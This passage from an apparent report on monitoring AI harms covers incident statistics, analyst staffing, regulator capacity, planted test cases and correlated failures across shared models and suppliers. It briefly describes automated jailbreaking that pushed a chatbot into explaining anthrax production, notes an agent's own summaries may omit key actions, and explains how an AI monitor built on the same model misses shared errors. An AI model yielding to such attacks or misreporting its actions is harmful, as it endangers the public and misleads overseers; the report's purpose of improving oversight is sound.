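| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

The self-harm question is classified as Mitigating, with a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. To calculate these weights, Mengesha and colleagues gave each total a range, judging that the true harm could be anywhere from half to twice their estimate and that exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A program then drew values from these ranges many times and recorded the resulting category each time.

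With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method uses the difference, a little under 70 percentage points, as the confidence that the direction is right. It splits that amount between Mitigating and Escalating and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that chatbots became safer.

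The program also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated. But Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses, so a mistake in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out. Treating the errors as unrelated therefore makes the result look less certain than it should. The ranges are rough guesses, though, and wider ones would lower the score.

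### When to give no answer

One of the two rules for abstaining limits how far apart experts' estimates can be. The other applies to trends taken from an incident database. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reporting no trend if a search finds fewer than three full matches in either period.

Their own search of the AI Incident Database for the self-harm question found two matches in 2024 and 12 in 2025, too few to support a trend from the database alone. Such a rule is useful because the number of harms in those entries rose from two to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, and almost all of the increase came from two entries that described a widespread problem instead of a single event.

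Deliberate attacks are especially hard to turn into rates, because attackers do not report their attempts and victims may never notice the failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on whether deepfake investment scams had become more harmful per attempt. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, but most did not mention AI, and nobody knows how many people the scammers approached. Abraham and colleagues asked a broader question about deepfakes, but abstaining seems wiser than relying on a label that changes with the rules.

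They also abstained on AI-enabled attacks against large financial firms. Data breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in one company's annual reports, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations supplied data. A team that presented it as progress would have been misled by a change in the chance of being reported, the third term in the formula.

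Declining to give a rate is most useful if the team writes down which figure was missing and who might have it. Governments, for example, may have enough data to answer a question that outside researchers cannot, because banks already report breaches to them.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a provider picks 3,000 chatbot sessions at random and its reviewers find no harm in any of them. The true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of harm in one session is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 are harmless is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is almost exactly 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

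If a team reviews *n* sessions and finds no harm, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a chatbot that handles a million sessions a month, a sample of 3,000 with no harmful sessions is still consistent with up to about 1,000 harmful sessions a month. To lower that limit to about 100, the team would need to review 30,000 sessions and find no harm. If reviewers find one harmful session among the 3,000, the upper limit on the rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

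The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2 in 1,000. It also assumes that the sessions are independent. If the 3,000 sessions come from 300 people, and the chatbot fails mainly for people who write in a particular language, the sample is closer to 300 checks than 3,000. Even a very large sample cannot show harm that happens after a session ends.

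### Estimating incidents that no list contains

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing one catch of animals, then counting how many animals in a second catch have tags. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains. Each list acts as a catch, and a patient on both lists is like a tagged animal caught again.

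Suppose one list has 60 AI incidents and another has 40, with 12 in common. The first list contains 12 of the second list's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. The two lists together contain 88 different incidents, so another 112 are on neither.

With only 12 in common, the estimate is rough. A standard correction for small numbers lowers it to about 191, with a 95% range from roughly 117 to 265. Even the bottom of that range is well above 88, so the team could be fairly sure it was missing incidents if the method's assumptions held.

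The most important assumption is that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers violate this assumption, because a widely covered incident will probably enter both and one that no newspaper covers will enter neither. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 24, the estimate would fall from 200 to 100, even though the true total had not changed.

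Public-health researchers often face the same problem. *The use of capture-recapture methods to provide better estimates of the burden*, a study of norovirus outbreaks from seafood in England, reports that its lists were likely to overlap too much because the same officials might notify several bodies. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two sources depend on each other requires a third.

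A team should therefore pair a press-based list with one from another source, such as complaints to a regulator or insurance claims. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) did this for deaths caused by police, comparing lists compiled from news reports with official data based on death certificates. If a team has only the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, it should treat the resulting count as a likely minimum.

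Poor matching instead raises the estimate. If the team recognised only 6 of the 12 shared incidents, perhaps because the two lists described them differently, it would estimate 400 incidents instead of 200. The OECD's monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so a lawsuit months after an injury can appear as a separate event. The team would need to merge such entries before making the estimate.

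Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on incomplete logs of AI agents. The method usually gave a range containing the true number, but it could fail without warning when its assumptions were wrong. It also cannot count incidents that had no chance of appearing on any of the lists, such as a missed tumour that nobody connects with the software.

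## How many people the work takes

Finding incidents and estimating rates both require people to read cases and decide whether they show real harm. A team can use simple arithmetic to work out how many people it needs, and that number depends far more on the number of false alarms than on the number of real incidents.

### From ten million sessions to 280 analysts

Suppose a provider's chatbots hold 10 million sessions a day, and 100 of them are serious enough to need human review (all figures here are illustrative). A detector, such as the classifiers companies run on messages, flags 90 of these. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions, or about 10,000, so the provider's analysts receive about 10,090 alerts a day.

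The detector finds 90% of real incidents (its recall), but only 0.9% of its alerts are real (its precision). Precision is this low because the detector wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions, and there are almost 100,000 harmless sessions for every serious one. For half the alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 111,000.

If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and six hours a day on reviews, one person can review 36 alerts a day. The provider would need about 280 analysts at work every day of the year. If each works 220 days a year, it would have to employ about 465. A team of ten could review 360 alerts a day and, if it picked them at random, would find about three of the 100 serious cases.

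The provider can cut the number of alerts by adding a second filter, perhaps a slower model that reads the entire conversation. Suppose this filter keeps 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones.

| | Detector alone | Detector and second filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 10,090 | 172 |
| Serious cases among them | 90 | 72 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 42% |
| Recall | 90% | 72% |
| Analysts needed each day | 280 | 5 |

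The second filter discards 18 serious cases that the detector had found, so the process misses 28 of the 100. A provider with 280 analysts would therefore find fewer cases with the filter than without it. But a team of ten would find 72 instead of three, and the review would take only half its time.

Analysts make mistakes too, especially if almost everything they read is a false alarm. If they recognised 90% of the serious cases that reached them, the process would find about 65 of the 100 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65).

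The number of people needed depends as much on the time per alert as on the number of alerts. A long log of an AI agent's actions might take an hour to read, and at that speed 172 alerts would need 29 people instead of five. Each serious case also needs follow-up, such as finding out which deployment was involved and warning the deployer. Even half an hour of follow-up on each of the 72 cases would take six more people.

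### Why a busy team falls behind

Five analysts can review 180 alerts a day. About 172 arrive on a usual day, which leaves time for only eight more. If a faulty update adds 40 alerts, the team needs five working days to catch up. With a sixth analyst, it could review 44 extra alerts a day and would catch up within a day. If one of the five falls ill, the team can review only 144 alerts a day, and the backlog grows by 28 a day.

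A standard result from queueing theory shows how quickly delays grow. For a single reviewer, the average time an alert waits is

waiting time = review time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. The formula assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take much longer to review than others. With ten-minute reviews, the average wait is 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80%, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. As *u* approaches 100%, the wait grows without limit, because the reviewer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

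Several reviewers who share a queue have shorter waits, but those waits still rise sharply as the team approaches full capacity. Under the same assumptions, an alert would wait 40 minutes on average with a team of five, which would be busy 96% of the time, and four minutes with a team of six, which would be busy 80% of the time. A manager trying to save money might well cut the sixth analyst's post because it would look underused.

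### How many people regulators have

Companies, not regulators, read sessions on this scale. Regulators check some of that work, investigate incidents and test models. Their staff numbers give an idea of how much checking they can do.

The EU AI Office has grown quickly. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at around 85, of whom about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted more than 200 people on that work. By mid-2026 the office had over 140 staff. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

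Other counts are lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined 71 people in that unit and the regulation and compliance unit. If all 71 only reviewed alerts, they would review about 2,560 a day, a quarter of what the detector in the example produces.

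The office has had trouble hiring. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn over $1 million. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff have to be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced in July 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had the job.

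In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the roughly 40 posts that the Commission expects to open in the two units during 2027, according to Politis. That would bring the units to about 110 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Pour Demain, a policy group, has recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Commission has not announced a plan to reach 160.

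The office's work has also grown to include supervising AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT falls into both groups.

Published headcounts for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, differ widely. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees. Transformer reported about 250 as of August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, so the New York Times figure probably counts only technical staff. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs.

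The US equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It requires US citizenship, and on the careers page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it, it describes its teams only as small. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the UK institute had more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding. If the UK figure is still about 250, the American centre has fewer than about 80 people. The American centre had about $15 million to spend this year.

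California and New York do not appear to have published how many people will read the incident reports their new laws require. The states may not need many, since few companies have to report, and only for a narrow set of incidents. It matters more whether anyone in those offices can read an agent's log well enough to check the company's account of it.

### Why headcount alone misleads

The EU AI Office has fewer technical specialists than the UK institute but much more power. It can demand documents, test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The UK institute cannot compel companies to do anything, and companies do not tell it how they train their models.

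The UK institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. This may be partly because companies choose to cooperate with the UK institute. A regulator with the power to fine them might find it harder to get that cooperation.

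CAISI has strong technical staff, but nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to them. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to block Mythos and Fable. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI still had no permanent leadership.

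In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. The officials might have more influence there, but a small team could lose much of its experience if they no longer had time for its daily work.

Legal limits can matter more than staff or influence, and hiring more people does not remove them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the break-in at Hugging Face fell into a murky area for enforcement because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

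A team also needs the right mix of skills. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a panel of 60 outside experts in areas such as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing and societal impact. They advise the AI Office and national authorities, but they are not extra staff who can work through a queue. For day-to-day monitoring, a team needs at least:

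- **People who know the industry.** A pharmacist can see in a minute that a chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose.
- **Engineers who can read logs.** They can work out what an agent did and which version of the model was running.
- **A statistician.** Someone has to design samples and notice when a trend is only a change in reporting.
- **Investigators and lawyers.** They know what the team can demand from a company and how to preserve evidence.

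One person may cover two of these roles, but a shortage in any of them can hold up the whole team. Suppose 34 of the 172 daily alerts concern medicines, and only one of the analysts is a pharmacist. The pharmacist can review 36 alerts a day, so would be busy 94% of the time. By the formula above, an alert about medicines would wait almost three hours on average, even if every other analyst had time to spare. While the pharmacist was on holiday, nobody could review those alerts properly.

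### Choosing what to read

No team of realistic size can read everything, so it has to choose. For urgent work, it is usually right to start with the cases that could do the most harm. An alert about an agent that can make payments would come before one about a chatbot that recommends restaurants. But the team may never reach the bottom of the list, where small harms that affect many people tend to stay, and then it won't find out if its ranking is wrong.

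Random samples can correct for this, but only for fairly common problems. An analyst who spends the whole year reading randomly chosen sessions, 36 a day for 250 days, would read 9,000. If 1% of all answers contain a minor mistake, that sample would measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But serious cases make up one session in 100,000 in the example, so the analyst could expect to find one about every eleven years. Sampling from the alerts that the filters discarded is a better way to find the serious cases they missed.

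A third option is to examine a few deployments thoroughly, as banking supervisors examine banks, and choose different ones each year. Reviewers can interview staff, read contracts and use the product as a customer would. They might notice faults that the provider's logs would not show, such as the pharmacy app's cut-off answers. But a team that completes 12 of these reviews a year would take 250 years to cover 3,000 deployments (illustrative figures). It could spend six reviews a year on the 30 largest, reviewing each one every five years, and choose the other six at random from the rest, so that no deployer could be sure of avoiding review.

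Regulators can also shift work to companies by having each provider review its own alerts and send only the totals. But the provider also sets the filter. If it tightened the filter, analysts would receive fewer alerts and confirm fewer serious cases, and the regulator might mistake the lower count for progress. A regulator should therefore ask for the recall and precision of the process along with the count, and for notice of any change to the filter.

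Independent auditors have less reason to make the results look good, but someone has to oversee them. Under a draft bill in the US Congress, CAISI would oversee organisations that audit AI models. Developers would need an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Auditors may also be hard to find. Christoph notes that the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the AI Office's unit. If auditors pay more than regulators, outsourcing could make it harder for regulators to hire.

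The EU AI Office also gets reports from outside, through channels it has opened for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies are especially useful sources because they see failures that never reach the model provider's logs. But each channel adds reports that staff must read. AI Founders expects such a small staff to mostly react to complaints, which would leave harms unnoticed when the victims don't recognise them.

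It makes sense for most small teams to spend most of their time on the most serious alerts but reserve a fixed share, perhaps a tenth, for random checks. They need to protect that time, because they will be tempted to drop the checks first when they are busy, which is also when they are most likely to be missing something.

### Using AI to sort the reports

Software that sorts alerts saves more work than any of these choices. In the example, the second filter cut the number of alerts that people had to read by a factor of almost 60.

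Supervisors already use AI for related work. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies use it to monitor communications and exposures (how much firms stand to lose). Paperjam's *L'IA bouscule à son tour les régulateurs financiers européens* describes how Europe's financial supervisors also have to rethink their working methods as the firms they oversee adopt AI. In November, the executive directors of the EU's securities markets authority and its anti-money-laundering authority discussed their ambitions for this change and the obstacles to it.

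The UK's AI Security Institute automates part of its testing. When a chatbot refused to explain how to make anthrax, the institute's experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. A person would have needed weeks to type them all. But testing for a known kind of failure is easier to automate than sorting incident reports, because the tester already knows what the failure looks like.

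An AI that sorts reports about another AI system may make the same mistakes as the system it monitors, especially if both run on the same model or were trained on similar data. If a chatbot wrongly tells a user that two drugs are safe together, a sorter built on the same model would probably judge the answer correct and discard the alert.

In the example, the second filter keeps 72 of the 90 serious cases that reach it. Suppose 20 of the 90 come from mistakes the filter also makes. It discards all 20 and keeps 80% of the other 70, which leaves 56. The analysts would see fewer serious cases than before and might conclude the chatbot had become safer.

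A team can reduce this risk by using a sorter from a different developer, though models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. It helps more to give the sorter an outside source to check against, such as a database of drug interactions, so that it does not rely on what it learned in training. For agents, the sorter should also get records of the agent's actions, such as files opened and payments made, because an agent's own summary may leave out the important part.

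### Checking what the filters discard

A team can measure how much its sorter misses by having people review some of the alerts it discards. In the example, the second filter discards 9,918 alerts a day, 18 of them serious. Reviewing a random sample of 300 discarded alerts would take an analyst more than eight working days and would probably turn up one serious case or none.

Concentrating on the alerts that the filter almost kept is more efficient. Suppose the 1,000 discarded alerts with the highest scores contain 12 of the 18 serious cases. A random sample of 300 of these alerts would contain three or four. If the analyst finds four serious cases in the sample, all 1,000 alerts probably contain about 13. The team should still check some low-scoring alerts, because a filter that makes the same mistakes as the chatbot could give a serious case a very low score.

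The team can't learn anything from these reviews about the ten serious sessions a day that the detector never flagged. Searching for them among almost 10 million unflagged sessions would be hopeless. To test the whole process, the team needs cases whose answers it already knows.

### Planting known cases

The team writes realistic examples of serious failures, or adapts real ones, and mixes them into the normal flow of sessions without telling the analysts which they are. Suppose it plants 50 cases and the process finds 36. The estimated recall is 72%. With only 50 cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, which follows from the usual formula for a proportion:

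1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50) ≈ 0.12

The true recall for cases like these is therefore probably between 60% and 84%. The team would have to plant four times as many cases to halve the margin. If the process found 31 of 50 cases the following quarter, measured recall would be ten points lower, but with tests this small, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 18 points.

The team should record the stage at which it missed each case. If the detector missed five of the 50, the second filter discarded nine and the analysts recognised all 36 that reached them, more training for the analysts would not help the team catch more cases. The team could loosen the second filter instead, if it had time to review the extra alerts.

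A team can also use recall to correct its incident count. If analysts confirm 72 serious cases a day and the process finds 72% of them, the true number is about 100. Given the margin of error, it could be between about 86 and 120. If the team repeats the recall test whenever it changes the filter, it can also tell whether a rise in confirmed cases comes from more harm or from a better filter.

This estimate holds only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. People tend to write examples of failures they already know about, in their own language, and a process can do well on those and miss the rest. The team could ask outsiders to write some cases, include several languages and borrow incidents from other industries. If a sorter runs on the same model as the chatbot, the cases should include mistakes the model is known to make. Even then, a good result is only weak evidence that the process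 would catch failures nobody has imagined.

If planted cases look artificial, analysts will learn to spot them and the measured recall will be too high. Someone must also keep a list of the planted cases so that the team can remove them from its statistics and avoid sending warnings about fictitious customers.

Regulators that never see a session can test their own reporting channels the same way. They could send a realistic report of a serious incident, agreed in advance with a senior official, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can act on it. One test email could have revealed the unattended mailbox in Australia before OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach arrived there.

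## Detecting failures with a shared cause

A team can use random checks and planted cases to learn how often AI systems fail, but not whether they will fail at the same time. For that, the team has to look for shared-cause failures, in which a single origin, such as a common model, supplier or update, causes several deployments to fail.

### How correlation changes the worst day

In the earlier example, 1,000 hospitals each had a 1% daily chance of an AI failure, so the average was ten failures a day whether or not the failures were linked (all figures in this example are illustrative). How much the daily number varies around ten depends on *r*, the correlation between failures at any two hospitals. It is 0 if a failure at one hospital makes a failure at the other no more likely, and 1 if the two systems always fail together.

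For *N* deployments that each fail with probability *p*, the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average. Each system adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each pair of systems adds another 2*rp*(1 − *p*). With 1,000 systems there are 499,500 pairs, so even a tiny correlation *r* matters.

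| Correlation (*r*) | Standard deviation of daily failures | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0.003 | 6 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 10 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 |

The last column is *N* divided by the term in square brackets. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of hospitals that fail varies from day to day as much as it would among only ten independent systems. Adding hospitals hardly raises this equivalent number, which can never exceed 1/*r* and would still be ten with 100,000 hospitals.

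A team can use the formula to estimate the correlation from its failure counts. If it counts ten failures a day on average, with a standard deviation of six instead of three, the correlation is roughly 0.003. The team should first adjust for ordinary patterns that also make the counts vary, such as hospitals using the systems less at weekends.

### Why a calm year reveals so little

Running the formula backwards works only if the data include days when many systems fail together. Suppose a fault in a model they share brings down all 1,000 systems on one day in 1,000, and about nine fail independently on every other day. The average is still ten failures a day, and the correlation is about 0.1.

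In 69% of years, the total failure would not happen. In those years, the team would count about nine failures a day, with a standard deviation of three, and would estimate the correlation at zero. By the rule of three, 365 days without a total failure show only that the daily chance of one is probably below 0.8%. At 0.8%, the correlation would be almost 0.5. A year without a total failure is consistent with anything from fully independent systems to an average of three total failures a year.

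The team would need about 3,000 calm days, or more than eight years, to lower the limit to one day in 1,000. The hospitals would have replaced the model several times by then.

Some shared causes are easier to detect. If the common model's performance varied from week to week, failures would rise and fall together at many hospitals, and the team would soon see this in the daily counts. The dangerous shared causes are rare and affect everyone, so a team has to look for them before they lead to failures. It can test whether different models make the same mistakes and find out which deployments rely on the same suppliers.

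### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

If hospitals used models from different companies, the models' failures might be closer to independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often different models make the same mistakes. It used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

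On the leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Comparing the models with random choice makes their agreement look more surprising than it is. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also agree more than a third of the time. This does not as easily explain why models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An industry that moves to the best models available may therefore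 become less diverse, even if it buys from many companies.

Kim and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2025 with similar findings. Goel and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than different people's did. All three studies tested models that are now well over a year old.

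The 60% figure is not the *r* in the formula. It measures whether two models give the same wrong answer once both are wrong, while *r* depends on how often both are wrong in the first place. A team could measure that by giving two products the same test questions. If each product gets 10% of them wrong, independent products would both be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 4% (illustrative figures), the correlation is

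(0.04 − 0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.33

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and compared some of the ratings with a person's. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the models' differences from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65. That probably overstates how much the models' errors have in common, because if the person misjudged a CV, every model that judged it correctly would appear to make the same error.

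The researchers then simulated job markets in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of the gap is due to error. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is less likely to get an interview elsewhere than the number of employers suggests. Each employer's own records would show nothing unusual, because every employer rejects three quarters of its applicants either way.

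### Mapping who depends on whom

AI systems can fail together because they make the same mistakes or because they depend on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report on monitoring AI in finance includes a case study of the generative AI supply chain, which it divides into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies also dominate cloud computing. Some of these companies sell services in several layers, so one company's failure could affect a bank in more than one way.

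The case study suggests judging each dependence by its criticality, concentration and substitutability:

- **Criticality:** would losing the service stop the bank from doing something essential?
- **Concentration:** how many other banks rely on the same supplier?
- **Substitutability:** how quickly, and at what cost, could the bank switch?

A supplier matters most to the whole system when all three answers are bad. If every bank used one company's model to summarise meetings, concentration would be extreme but an outage would do little harm.

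UK figures in the case study show why a team should keep asking. The three most common model providers made up 18% of those that financial firms named in a survey in 2022, and 44% in 2024. The top three cloud providers had a share of about three quarters. Firms rated only about 16% of their externally supplied AI uses as highly material, but these were their own judgements, and a firm can easily underrate a service it has never had to do without.

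Supervisors have made less progress on substitutability. The Board found little evidence that authorities were examining it in depth, and the authorities' surveys generally left out the AI suppliers. Asking each firm for its backup plan is a start, but the plans also have to work when many firms use them at once. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 lenders use one supplier, and all of them name the same backup, which already serves 300 others (illustrative figures). Each plan looks sensible on its own, but if the first supplier failed, the backup would suddenly have 700 customers, more than twice its usual number, and might fail too.

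A small team can put the answers in one table, with a row for each important deployment. Here is an invented example:

| Service | Supplier | Underlying model | Cloud | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A, loan scoring | Supplier 1 | Model X | Cloud P | Supplier 2 |
| Lender B, loan scoring | Supplier 2 | Model X | Cloud Q | Staff |
| Lender C, fraud checks | Supplier 3 | Model Y | Cloud P | Supplier 1 |
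| Lender D, fraud checks | Supplier 4 | Model Z (open-weight) | Own servers | None |

Some of the four lenders could fail together even though they have four suppliers. A and B rely on the same model, and A's backup would fail with it. A and C rely on the same cloud, and so does C's backup. Lender D has its own copy of Model Z, an open-weight model, so it would keep running if any of the clouds went down. But D would share any weakness in Model Z with everyone else who downloaded the model.

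Official registers can fill in part of the table. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, and European supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers to designate as critical. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which gives financial regulators direct powers over it.

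Both lists start from the supplier, so a team still has to find out which model each service uses. Contracts may not show this. The Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, and a free download would not appear in a register of contracts.

If a supplier won't name its model, the team can compare the product's mistakes with those of known models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Agreement this close would justify asking the supplier directly whether the models share an origin, though it doesn't prove that they do.

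The map also needs a column for the country whose laws govern each supplier. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, suddenly cutting off Europe. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), described the episode in a speech, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Access to one model returned weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations that the US administration had vetted. A bank with contracts at two cloud companies would still have lost the models, even though nothing had broken.

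### Putting a number on concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. It runs from near zero, for many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for one that serves everyone. Suppose that four suppliers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an industry's deployments (illustrative shares). The index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

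If the first two suppliers build on the same underlying model, 70% of deployments depend on that model. The index for models is then

70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400

Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two deployments picked at random share a supplier or model. Here it is 30% for suppliers and 54% for models. We can use these figures from the map to estimate the average correlation in the correlation formula. Suppose two deployments have a correlation of 0.5 if they share the relevant layer and 0 if they don't. The average correlation is then 0.15 if the relevant layer is the supplier and 0.27 if it is the model. This makes 1,000 deployments equivalent to about seven independent systems if the supplier is the relevant layer, and fewer than four if the model is.

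The 0.5 is a guess, so the team should use the result to compare layers or years, not to predict the size of a failure. The team should also calculate the index separately for critical services. A supplier with 10% of all deployments might have 80% of those that approve payments, and the overall index would not show this.

### What bank supervisors are doing

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) ranks the features of AI that could make a financial crisis more likely or worse. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues wrote the report for a committee of scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The difficulty of monitoring AI ranks first. The small number of providers and the widespread use of similar models, both forms of shared dependence, rank second and third. Excessive trust in AI and the speed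 of automated decisions rank just below.

The ranking supports treating monitoring as part of the problem. Supervisors need to know which banks rely on a model to judge the other risks. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the main companies developing AI are outside financial supervisors' reach. The report calls for more staff and technical resources for supervisors, labels that tell customers when a financial product uses AI, and rules that make AI providers and users bear some of the risk. It also proposes changes to capital and liquidity requirements and stronger circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast. A pause could help if similar models all sold at once, but it would do little for a bank whose fraud checks had stopped working.

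By summer 2026, attention had shifted to cyberattacks. In June, the ESRB raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" (*Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). The ECB told the large banks it supervises to prepare action plans by 31 October. The order also covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026).

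*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators were questioning banks about their use of advanced models. They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a disruption. The article relies on unnamed sources and doesn't make clear whether the regulators are combining the banks' answers.

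Combining the banks' recovery plans would be the most useful step for detecting shared causes. One bank's plan shows whether that bank has a backup, but comparing all the plans would let the ECB see how many banks have chosen the same one. This would take a few analysts some weeks, and no bank could do it alone. The need is growing, since The Brussels Times reported that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI.

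### Seven outages in seven days

A map shows which systems could fail together, but when several do fail within days of one another, a team has to judge whether they had a common cause. In November 2026, seven well-known organisations had technical failures within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, collected the explanations.

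| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failure during a server upgrade, linked to a "latent defect" in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
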